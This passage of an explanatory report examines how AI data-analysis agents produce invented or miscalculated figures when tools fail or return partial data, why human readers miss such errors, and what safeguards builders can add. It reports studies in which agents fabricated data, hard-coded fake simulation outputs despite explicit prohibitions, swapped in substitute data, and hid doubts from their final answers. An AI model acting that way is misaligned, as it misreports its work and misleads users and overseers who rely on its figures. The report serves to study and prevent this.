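These percentages overstate how often the model made up a number. Sethi and colleagues also count a response as fabrication if it repeats the unusable content, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", which a user would notice at once. They also count responses that treat missing data as zero, which are more dangerous because zero looks like a finding. The published rates combine these cases with invented numbers, so 14.10% is an upper limit on the share of responses that invented a number in this test.

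The prompt also contributed by telling the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 10.17%. The judge may have favoured the tested model, which is from the same family, and the researchers checked its labels against one person's for only 30 responses. Agreement on the relevant ones was 94.4%. Three other models gave similar results, with higher rates for the smaller ones, but none of them is among the strongest of 2026 either.

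A user would have had little warning of these problems, since only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and said it might be unreliable.

Kuznetsov and colleagues recorded a similar failure in a system that answers questions about local climate. When the data extraction failed and left an empty table, the system still wrote a fluent answer, with no climate-model data and no warning to the user. In another case, the system searched for past natural disasters near a coastal city prone to storm surges and found none, because the source had gaps in how it assigned disasters to places. A reader could easily take "no disasters recorded" to mean that the city is safe, just as the manager could take "no refunds" to mean that South's customers were satisfied.

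### The tool returns part of the data

Incomplete data are harder to recognise, because the agent has something real to work with. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents 30 multi-step tasks, which involved work such as reading files, querying a database and adding up the results. In each run they made one tool fail in one of nine ways, such as locking the database or denying the agent permission to read a file. Every task had another route to the answer, so an agent could still succeed if it noticed the problem and changed its approach.

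Four models completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one.

| Model | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

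"Honest failure" means that the agent reported the problem or gave no result. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but gave a false answer more than three times as often. A builder who compared only their correct answers would miss this difference.

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. The agent had added the rows correctly, but the tool had returned only half of them.

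Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, a category that includes any answer with wrong or unsupported values. By this report's definitions, 32,000 is a miscalculated figure, because it comes from real data with rows missing. The study's rates of 6 to 26% therefore combine invented and miscalculated figures without separating them. If the manager checked only whether a calculation exists, she would miss an error like the 32,000.

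Partial data led to a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs, more than twice the rate for any other fault. This figure may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault occurred, the tool's output contained nothing that could be cut. When the system refused permission to read a file, the agent admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and gave a false answer in 15.3%.

To check whether what the tool returned caused this difference, the researchers made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents gave a false answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit message that the data were unavailable.

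The agents rarely questioned the data they received. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, they repeated the call at most once. When the researchers removed the step in which the model writes out its reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, while correct answers stayed at about 45%. Writing out the reasoning seems to have made the agents more likely to admit failure instead of giving a false answer, but no more likely to find the correct one.

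Kaynar and colleagues also found fewer false answers in runs where the agent retried a failing call three or more times. This doesn't show that retrying helps, because they counted only retries of calls that visibly failed. A call that returns partial data appears to succeed, so the most dangerous runs were automatically placed in the group with few retries. Some of the false answers may also have had nothing to do with the faults. The researchers ran the tasks with working tools too but don't report the error rate for those runs.

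The results for incomplete data seem to contradict Sethi and colleagues, who found few dishonest responses when data broke off early. The difference probably comes from the questions. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value that lay beyond the point where the data broke off, so the gap was obvious. A gap is harder to notice in a sum, because an agent can add up half a column as easily as a whole one. The manager mostly asks for totals and comparisons, so the higher rate is more relevant to her.

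The studies also differ on signalled failures. These led to no dishonest responses in Sethi and colleagues' main test but to some false answers in Kaynar and colleagues'. The likely reason is that Kaynar and colleagues' tasks offered other ways to reach an answer, and an agent could make a mistake in one of them. Two of their four models were also from the old Llama 3.1 family.

A gap in the data can carry over into later runs. In one case from Kuznetsov and colleagues' catalogue, a tool accepted a request for a period that ended in the future. It returned the data that existed, reported success for the whole period and saved the incomplete file under the full date range. Every later request for those dates would have received the same file, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed the gap.

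### The code fails and the agent fills in the values

Sometimes an agent produces the missing data itself. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, asked coding agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. The agents used models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek V3.2. None of them fully reproduced a single paper, and in several tasks the researchers found made-up data. The same sequence recurred:

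1. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, but the code crashed, ran too slowly or did not settle on a result.
2. Instead of finding the cause, the agent filled the output files with fixed values, simplified formulas or curves that it had fitted by hand.
3. The files had the required format, so the substitution was hard to detect from the files alone.

In one task, the code generated the chart data from an exponential decay formula with hard-coded decay rates instead of using the simulation. The values in several charts were wrong by orders of magnitude.

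The task instructions had explicitly forbidden such outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the agents gradually stopped following the instruction during a long run of writing code, correcting it and producing files. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they don't report how often agents made up data. Reproducing a physics paper is also much harder than comparing two sales regions, so the code had far more opportunities to fail.

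A failed download can also lead agents to invent figures in more ordinary work. In two of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems, agents that could not download climate data filled the variables with random numbers and gave them names that suggested real model output. In another run, every route to a climate archive failed, the last one at a payment page, and the agent made up the data. A person discovered this by reading the final response. The researchers also found stand-in climate tables that cited real datasets but did not come from them.

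The simplest test for an invented figure is to look for a calculation, but in these cases an invented figure can pass this test. Suppose the manager's spreadsheet fails to open and the agent writes a program with "sample" sales of 100 and 112 for North. The program runs without an error, and the record contains a calculation with the result 12%. The only sign of trouble is that the 100 and the 112 appear in the code but not in any data read from the spreadsheet. A user who cannot read Python may still recognise a list of typed-in numbers, but only if the product shows the code and the user thinks to look.

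### The question assumes something that does not exist

Even when every tool works, a user can request something that the data do not contain. In one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' cases, the agent had to count the days on which humid heat exceeded a limit, but it had only monthly averages. A month that averaged 25 degrees might have had no days above 30 degrees, or ten. The report still included conclusions about daily conditions. The manager would create the same situation if she asked for each region's best week and her file had one row per month.

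It is hard to measure how often agents invent figures. Sethi and colleagues' benchmark included another 336 questions about values that the tool did not claim to provide. They left these out of the main results because the judge tended to mark truthful refusals as dishonest. A person checked a sample of ten such labels and disagreed with all of them.

A published example may be *Total Experience*, the consulting firm KPMG's October 2025 report on how companies around the world were using AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 references accurately pointed to a real source. (A "hallucination" is false content that a language model presents as fact.) Another 28 seemed to match a real source but had a paraphrased title or some other false detail, so the count of 5 makes the references look somewhat worse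 than they were. The remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. GPTZero compared 33 claims with the most likely source for each and judged that the sources supported 12, partly supported 7 and did not support 14. One claim, about a Japanese railway's use of AI agents, apparently relied on a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, as Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* points out. But the Financial Times verified the inaccuracies too. Its article, which Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, quotes UBS calling the report's claims about the bank "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed the report's claims about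 them. KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated.

The cause is less certain. GPTZero thinks it likely that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool supplied them too readily. That would fit a request that assumes such examples exist. However, GPTZero inferred this from the pattern of errors, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. Most of the disputed claims were also about what companies do, so the case is better evidence about invented facts than about invented statistics.

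### A remembered number enters the report

Language models can reproduce statistics from their training text alongside figures from the user's data. One of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems described an inland city as "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although this distance was not in the data it had received. The number was roughly right, but nothing in the answer distinguished it from the numbers that came from the data.

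Such a number counts as invented even if it happens to be true, because the reader can't tell a correct memory from a confused or outdated one. A number can easily go out of date, wherever it came from. For example, the KPMG report's user figures for the health platform Doctolib seemed to be from 2022, according to GPTZero.

A false reference can make a number that an agent recalled from memory look as though someone had checked it. Kuznetsov and colleagues audited a literature review in which an agent cited 21 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly publications. Seven had not appeared in any of the agent's search results.

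The risk of an invented figure is probably greatest where the report compares the manager's results with outside figures. In "North's growth of 30% is well above the industry average of 4%", the 30% may come from her spreadsheet and the 4% from the model's memory. If she attached only the spreadsheet and the agent had no web search, the 4% must have come from the model's memory.

### Doubts that the report leaves out

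Agents sometimes write a warning in their reasoning but leave it out of their report. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools whose output the researchers had altered. In an arithmetic test, the model wrote and ran a program, and the researchers then changed every number in the program's output, so 50 might become 60 or -60. In a web search test, they rewrote the search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one.

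On average, the models passed on the false number in 35.5% of the arithmetic runs and the plausible false answer in 68.0% of the search runs. They often did so even when they could answer correctly without the tool. In the arithmetic test, the GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, but they still reported the false number for about half or more of those problems.

Some models' reasoning mentioned a conflict before they gave a false answer. Two versions of Qwen 3 provide their full reasoning, so the researchers could read what came before each false answer in the arithmetic test. The smaller version's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these cases and included the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger version, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. GPT and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning. The GPT summaries rarely mentioned a conflict, but they may have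 left out doubts that were in the full reasoning.

Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers with false content included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, the model that gave warnings most often, the figure was 1.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the reasoning summaries available for its false search answers, but none of those answers warned the user.

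Six models adopted a false output in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output as part of the question. Yang and colleagues note that the two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to tools. Still, the gap suggests that models can detect many of these errors but are less likely to reject the number when a tool has produced it.

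A real code tool does not secretly change its output, so 35.5% is not an estimate of how often working agents report false calculations. The manager's agent is more likely to get a false number from a mistake in its own program, such as counting an order twice. No one has tested whether agents are as silent about their doubts in that situation. False search results are a more realistic danger. In a smaller test, four newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each passed on about half of the plausible wrong answers.

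A model may explain away an anomaly. For more than two years, one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems swapped latitude and longitude when looking up local species, so the lists came from the wrong part of the planet. When a deep-sea fish appeared in the answer to a question about an inland garden, the model took it as a sign that the sea was nearby. People had casually reviewed such answers several times without noticing the error.

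### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that models guess partly because of how developers score them. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Guessing can then raise the score but never lower it, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none.

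Guessing can raise a model's score substantially over a whole test. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. A second model that gets the same 60 right, guesses the other 40 and gets a quarter of those right scores 70. The second model ranks higher, although it has given 30 false answers.

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing a worse choice than answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* - 3(1 - *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 75%. In the example, the model that guessed would now score -20, and the one that didn't guess would still score 60.

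Tests of tool use often have the same flaw. Sethi and colleagues point out that they usually check whether the agent reached the right answer. If a tool fails and the agent can't get the right answer, an invented bank balance and an honest report of the failure both count as wrong. A developer comparing two models by these scores would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

Scoring cannot explain every case. An agent that adds up half of a table is not knowingly guessing if nothing in the tool's output shows that rows are missing. The prompt can also leave the model without an acceptable way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts in nine frameworks, which are software packages that programmers use to build agents. None of the prompts included instructions for when a tool fails. The highest rate of dishonest responses, 24.67%, came with CrewAI's prompt, which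 had the most forceful wording about giving a final answer. The researchers used a slightly different procedure for that test, so the comparison is rough, but adding an instruction to declare whether the lookup had failed lowered the rate considerably. An end-user builder could create the same pressure when a file fails to open by including a seemingly harmless line such as "Always answer with a figure".

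## Can users find the errors by reading the answer?

The manager usually reads her agent's report, perhaps with a short description of the method, before deciding whether to use the figures. She can't read Python, but she can use her knowledge of the business to look for results that make no sense. When researchers tested people in roughly her position, even those who were looking for errors missed many of them.

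### Readers with a warning and a bonus

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to judge eight analyses by an AI. None had worked as a programmer or data scientist, and all used marketing data for decisions at least once a month. The data covered 27 weeks of marketing and sales at a hypothetical TV company. The questions were ones a manager might ask, such as why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates or how discounts affect sales.

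The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which was already a year old. It wrote code until the code ran without an error, then described its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions where they didn't match the code. The participants saw only the descriptions.

Participants had good reason to read carefully. Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

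Even so, the group didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Between them they reported 79 flaws, about 72% of which concerned technical content, so a lack of training didn't stop people from criticising the methods. They were better at objecting to something in the text than at noticing an omission. For example, most didn't notice that the analysis of sales peaks had ignored the time of year. Some objections were mistaken. The AI had fitted a model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, which is common practice, but one participant wanted the larger share for testing.

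One of the flaws that everybody missed took no technical knowledge to spot. The task was to find the levels of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, "within reasonable ranges". The AI considered only levels that had already occurred during the 27 weeks. If the company had never spent more than 50,000 a week on advertising, the analysis could recommend spending 50,000 but never 60,000, even if sales had risen with every increase. Spending more than before is an obvious idea in marketing.

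The limit may be statistically defensible, because the model is fitted to past weeks, which provide little information about higher spending. But a reader who doesn't notice the limit will mistake the best spending level in the data for the best possible level.

Other results were hard to judge even with careful reading. One description gave a mean squared error of about 134 million as the reason for its choice of model. This is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, so a typical error is closer to the square root, about 11,600. Readers couldn't tell whether that was small because the description didn't include the usual level of sales. A chief marketing officer in the study complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

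### Numbered steps and suggested alternatives

Virk and Liu thought readers might overlook decisions buried in paragraphs, or accept them because they couldn't think of an alternative. They recruited 18 more people with similar backgrounds and produced new answers to the same eight tasks, laid out in clear steps. For half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to each step, such as a different way to measure the model's errors. Nine people judged each version of each answer.

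Participants noticed only one of the flaws much more often when the answer was in steps. The question was how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Eight of nine participants noticed this with the steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey. These groups are small, and if the layout made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in seven. The flaw was also fairly obvious, since the question gave a range and the answer used a single price.

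When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine participants noticed the single price. Across the eight tasks, participants found the most flaws with alternatives in four and found more with the steps alone in three. Where the alternatives helped, they were often unrelated to the flaws people found, so they may have helped by encouraging closer reading. But many alternatives that pointed directly to a flaw had little effect. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical or focused too much on methods. Adding "list the alternatives you considered" to an agent's standing instructions may therefore make its reports longer without helping the builder judge them.

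Some people recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others didn't. Neither professional experience nor the time they spent on a task explained the difference.

Both surveys were small, and all the tasks used one marketing dataset. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes than Llama 3.1, although the rest may be no easier to notice. People might also do better with data from their own company. In other ways, the test was easier than ordinary use. Virk and Liu had checked that the descriptions matched the code, and the numbers came from code that had run, so participants never had to recognise an invented figure. The manager can't be sure that either condition holds for her agent's report.

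### Analysts who could inspect the data

An earlier study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), gave people with more training much more to inspect. The 22 participants worked at a large software company and had experience in data analysis. They checked answers from Code Interpreter, an early version of ChatGPT's code execution. They could see the explanation, the code, the original table and intermediate tables with the data after each major step, and they could sort and filter all the tables. Eight of the ten answers contained an error, and the participants had practised on another faulty answer first.

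The participants carried out 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty answers, and noticed a possible problem in 34. This isn't a detection rate, because some of their suspicions concerned correct answers and Gu and colleagues don't report how many final verdicts were right. The ways in which people noticed problems are more informative:

- One participant saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films and knew that it didn't belong there.
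- Another looked through the original table and found that the AI had left "Nivea Men" products out of a ranking of Nivea products.
- A third repeated the AI's steps by sorting and filtering the tables, and got a different result.

Only the first of these problems was visible in the answer itself. The others required the data.

Participants didn't need to know Python to find problems. Those who could filter, sort and combine tables in another language could often follow the comments in the code, and one person who had never programmed noticed a problem by looking through the tables. This is encouraging for the manager, who can presumably sort and filter a spreadsheet. However, the two studies had different participants, tasks and materials, so we can't tell from them whether training or access to the data mattered more.

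Access to the data didn't always help. One question was how many items bought in November were returned. The AI counted units, but participants had a fuller description of the goal, which called for the number of different products. One participant went through the original data by hand but used the AI's explanation and code to decide what result to expect. This checked the arithmetic but repeated the AI's misreading of the question, so the participant got the same number and accepted it.

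People often noticed errors sooner when the AI stated its assumptions. In a question about hotel rankings, the AI explained that it had assumed a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The column was actually a yes-or-no marker, and participants who read the assumption could check it against the description of the data. If the AI hadn't stated the assumption, the ranking would have looked just as convincing.

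### Newer tools that show the steps

Several newer tools show users more of the work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, a spreadsheet agent based on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Pista pauses after each step, explains what it did and can show the formula and the cells it used. The user can change a step and have the agent redo the later ones. Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, completed one task with Pista and another with a plain version that changed the spreadsheet and then summarised the changes.

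| Average per session | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Details in the participant's explanation of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of the task's requirements met | 53% | 50% |

With Pista, participants could explain much more about what the agent did, but their finished spreadsheets were hardly better. They detected slightly more problems, but the tool itself had pointed out some of these. Only 6 of the 16 participants used the feature that showed the formulas. Participants trusted Pista more because they could inspect its steps, and one said this made thorough checking feel less necessary. If that reaction is common, showing the steps could make some people check less.

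Users can also review a plan before the agent starts. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for an Excel agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent asked clarifying questions, then wrote an editable plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The 24 participants preferred this to an agent that began work immediately, but their final workbooks showed no notable differences. Because the tasks were open-ended, the study provides little evidence about whether people catch a wrong figure.

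Such a plan could still help the manager. If a step read "Compare the last two quarters" but she wanted to compare years, she could correct it before the agent calculated anything. But Kumar and colleagues kept technical details out of the plans to make them easy to read, and many errors arise in those details. A one-sentence step would not have revealed the overly strict cut-off that excluded 184 eyes from the hospital study.

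### Accepting an answer without checking it

The participants in Virk and Liu's surveys and in Gu and colleagues' study knew they were supposed to find errors, but nobody asks the manager to do that when she opens a report before a meeting. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, examines what people do when they can consult an AI but don't have to. It reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

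Participants solved seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

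| Help available | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| AI that gave the correct answer | 71.0% |
| AI that gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Those who had access to the AI rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Their confidence didn't reliably fall as the AI gave more wrong answers.

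Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% probably overstates it, because some participants who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake alone. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people without AI got more than half of their answers wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, although it also includes puzzles on which people never consulted the AI.

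In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without these incentives, but still accepted more than half. Because they received both money and feedback, we can't tell which of the two helped. Virk and Liu's participants also had a financial incentive, but they received no feedback while they worked. The manager doesn't get immediate feedback either, and she may learn that a growth rate was wrong only months later or not at all.

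A motivated person can check the answer to a puzzle like the bat-and-ball question in a minute, because the question contains everything needed. A data-analysis report that North grew by 12% doesn't include what the manager needs to check that figure. With more effort she might judge the report's reasoning better, but she still couldn't tell whether the agent read all the rows.

### How business users say they check

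Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of "more than 100" business users. Databox sells an AI analysis product that connects to a company's data, and presents such connections as the solution to the problems that respondents reported. About 42% of the respondents were managers, and 61% came from companies with 51 to 1,000 employees. Respondents could select several answers when asked how they had verified AI output in the previous 30 days.

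| What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Asked a different AI the same question | 37% |
| Made a rough mental check | 32% |
| Compared the answer with a number they already trusted | 30% |
| Asked a colleague to look at it | 29% |
| Recomputed the numbers from the source data | 23% |
| Run the same prompt again in the same AI | 15% |
| Checked the AI's reasoning step by step | 15% |
| Nothing they would call verification | 14% |

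With about 100 respondents, the 37% would have a margin of error of nine or ten points even in a random sample, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. Databox is too strict in counting only recomputing as real verification, because comparing the answer with a number someone already trusts also tests it against something outside the AI's answer. But a rough mental check depends entirely on what the reader expects, and a second AI may misread an ambiguous question in the same way as the first.

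Only 39% of the respondents fully trusted AI for analysis that they shared with leadership, but 69% often or always used it for that purpose. Some 74% reported having shared or acted on an AI-generated number that later turned out to be wrong, so distrust alone evidently doesn't lead people to check.

The survey also tested respondents by showing them an AI-written business summary with three errors, together with the underlying data. They selected problems from a list of six, three of which were real. Only 5% found all three errors, 51% found one and 25% found none. Someone who picked a single item at random would have an even chance of choosing a real error, so the 51% isn't strong evidence that respondents could spot errors. Some respondents (14%) also marked a correct average as wrong.

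Databox reports that people who said they recompute from source data caught nearly three times as many errors as those who said they ask another AI. The comparison covers only "engaged" respondents, and the groups must have been small. People who recompute may also be more careful in general.

### What reading can and cannot reveal

Readers can catch an error if it conflicts with another part of the report, with the question or with what they already know. The manager's sales report could contain such errors and others she has no way to notice.

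| What the report contains | What she can notice |
|---|---|
| "North grew by 30%, from 100 to 150" | The figures contradict each other, because a rise from 100 to 150 is 50% |
| Regional shares that add up to 120% | The total is impossible |
| Sales this year in a region that the company left two years ago | She knows that there were none |
| "Growth is the increase in the number of orders" | She wanted growth in sales |
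| The effect of one price, when she asked about a range | The answer doesn't cover the question |
| "North grew by 8%", based on ten months of data | Nothing |
| "North grew by 12%", although the spreadsheet never opened | Nothing |

She can catch the first five errors only if she reads attentively, and the fourth only if the agent also states its definition. Virk and Liu's participants often missed errors that were just as visible. Even a perfect reader would miss the last two.

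Readers can rarely spot a wrong number from the rest of the report, because the model writes the text to fit it. If the agent's code wrongly returns 8% for North, the report may include a plausible paragraph about a maturing market. One summary in the hospital study similarly explained away a reversed effect.

The manager's own knowledge doesn't help much either, because she usually knows only a plausible range for a figure. Suppose she would believe any growth rate for North between 5% and 40%, and the correct rate is 30%. She would question an answer of 300%, but not one of 8% or 12%. If she knew the rate precisely enough to reject 12%, she would have little need for the agent to calculate it.

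Many wrong numbers are likely to fall within her range. A slightly wrong filter often changes a result only a little, as with the 184 missing eyes, which were about 3% of the total. An invented figure is likely to look plausible because ordinary growth rates are more common in a model's training text than absurd ones.

Her expectations could also lead her to reject a correct figure of 60% for North's growth and accept a wrong one of 25%. She can't tell from the report alone which figure is right, so she has to check the report against another source, such as the spreadsheet.

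## What can the builder put into the agent to prevent invented figures?

The manager can't spot an invented 12% by reading the report, so it would be better to prevent the agent from writing it. She can change the standing instructions herself. Changing what the tools return, or having a program check the answer, usually requires a programmer or at least a coding agent. The most thorough designs also need a specially trained model.

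### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% with a short addition to the prompt. The model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The instruction told it to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, with examples such as an error, an empty result or unreadable text. Responses changed from dishonest to honest on 92 of the 688 questions, and from honest to dishonest on one.

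An instruction to check that the tool's output contained the requested information helped less. Dishonest responses fell to 6.54% when the researchers added it to the prompt, and to 4.51% when they used it to replace the line telling the model to base its answer on the tool's value.

Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the named failure state. If a model has to check the tool return but its prompt describes only one kind of reply, it has no obvious way to respond when the check fails. FAILED gives it another permitted reply. The position of the line probably helps too, because the model continues its own text, and a bank balance is unlikely to follow "FAILED". The instruction also listed most of the failure types in the test, so naming the failure state may not explain the whole improvement.

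The same addition worked with the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents, though less completely. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. These results are probably a better guide for a builder than the 0.87%, because her standing instructions will also contain other demands. All of them come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show whether the instruction works with other models.

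A missing status line is also a reason to distrust a report. The model fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases when it left the line out, whereas more than 99% of its responses were honest when it declared FAILED.

The main unknown is how often the line causes false alarms, because every tool return in the test was unusable. An agent that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. A builder who adds the line should also try it on a complete file to see whether the agent rejects good data.

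### When the agent doesn't notice the gap

The status line depends on the model detecting the problem. If the spreadsheet lacks North's last two months, the agent can add up the remaining rows and write "OK" without violating the instruction, because it detected no failure.

Kaynar and colleagues found this limit when they told their agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, and correct answers barely changed. The improvement was largest where the tool returned an error. For example, false answers fell from 15% to 6% when the agent was denied permission to read a file, but rose from 38% to 40% when the tool returned only part of the data.

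An instruction to look for problems goes a little further. In their study of secretly altered tool output, Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. The first was to compare tool output with what the model already knew and with the requirements of the task, the second was to verify conflicting output by using tools again, and the third was to report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer. The tools included web search, code and a second language model that summarised documents for the agent. The researchers planted a false claim in each summary.

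| Instruction | False search result passed on | False summary passed on | False calculation passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare with existing knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify with more tool use | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing worked best for searches and summaries, but it also led the models to treat good information as suspect. With unaltered search results, their accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Verifying left accuracy almost unchanged, so Yang and colleagues recommend starting with it.

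Even so, the models passed on 70% of the false search results. The calculation test may understate the benefit of verifying, because the researchers altered the output of every program, including any that the model ran as a check. In ordinary use, a second program that calculates the total differently could expose a mistake in the first, unless it makes the same mistake.

### Tools that report what is missing

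Sethi and colleagues suggest turning failures that the tool doesn't report into errors before they reach the model, because their model handled errors honestly. A small program between the tool and the model could do this. If the refunds column came back blank, the program would replace the tool's "ok" with an error such as "refunds column contains no values".

They have not tested the idea, but Kaynar and colleagues' experiment that varied what tools returned supports it. Replacing partial data with a message that the data were unavailable more than halved the share of false answers. The benefit depended on the model. The share fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

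Such a program first has to detect that data is missing, and missing rows are harder to detect than a blank column. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose a delivery manifest, a record of what the agent requested, what arrived and what was dropped. The manager's spreadsheet should have 48 rows, one per month for each of two regions over two years. For the incomplete file, the manifest would show that 48 rows were requested, 46 arrived, and North's last two months were missing.

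The simplest safeguard is to return a row count with every query result. A database tool that cuts off long results can add the count automatically, because it can count the rows it leaves out. A program that opens a spreadsheet can count 46 rows, but it can't detect that there should be 48 unless somebody has recorded the expected number.

Two incidents in Kuznetsov and colleagues' catalogue show how specific these messages have to be. In one system, the component that searched the scientific literature broke, and the software recorded each crash as a search with no results. The system kept answering without literature until someone reviewed the logs and found 28 identical errors. In another, a tool saved a file with data for June to August and later returned it when the agent asked for all months. The agent received a message that the file matched its request, but the message did not mention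 months, so the agent could not have noticed the gap.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also ban made-up substitutes, so a tool in their systems that can't reach its source has to return a failure that identifies the missing piece. Real data can be a misleading substitute too. One of their agents had selected ten climate models for a regional study, three of them for their high resolution. A later session replaced those three with standard-resolution versions and presented the result as the original selection. The manager's agent would do something similar if it filled in North's missing November figure with the one from the previous November. That may be a reasonable estimate, but the report has to disclose the substitution.

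A stricter approach is to let the agent use only tools that an expert has checked. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an evaluation by Zhou, Qian and Leung in which models solved about 5% of tasks at the first attempt when they wrote their own code, and 82% when they had to use validated tools. However, the evaluation covered only seven tasks, all in hydrology. For the sales agent, a programmer could write and test one tool that calculates growth net of refunds, leaving the agent to choose only the region and the period. That would mainly prevent miscalculated figures, and it would work only for questions that somebody had foreseen. Apart from this evaluation, the proposals rest on researchers' experience with their own systems, and nobody has measured how many errors each one prevents.

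Labeling search results helped much less. When Yang and colleagues marked altered search results as low-reliability and told the models to consider the label, the models still passed on 70.3% of the false answers, compared with 75.4% without the labels or the instruction. A builder who gives the agent web search can't count on it to discard results from poor sources, even when they are labeled.

### A program that checks the answer

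The builder can have a second language model review the report before the manager sees it, but that model may also reject correct answers. In an early version of their checker, Kaynar and colleagues asked a model whether each answer was invented. It rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones (39 and 46, out of 118 rejections).

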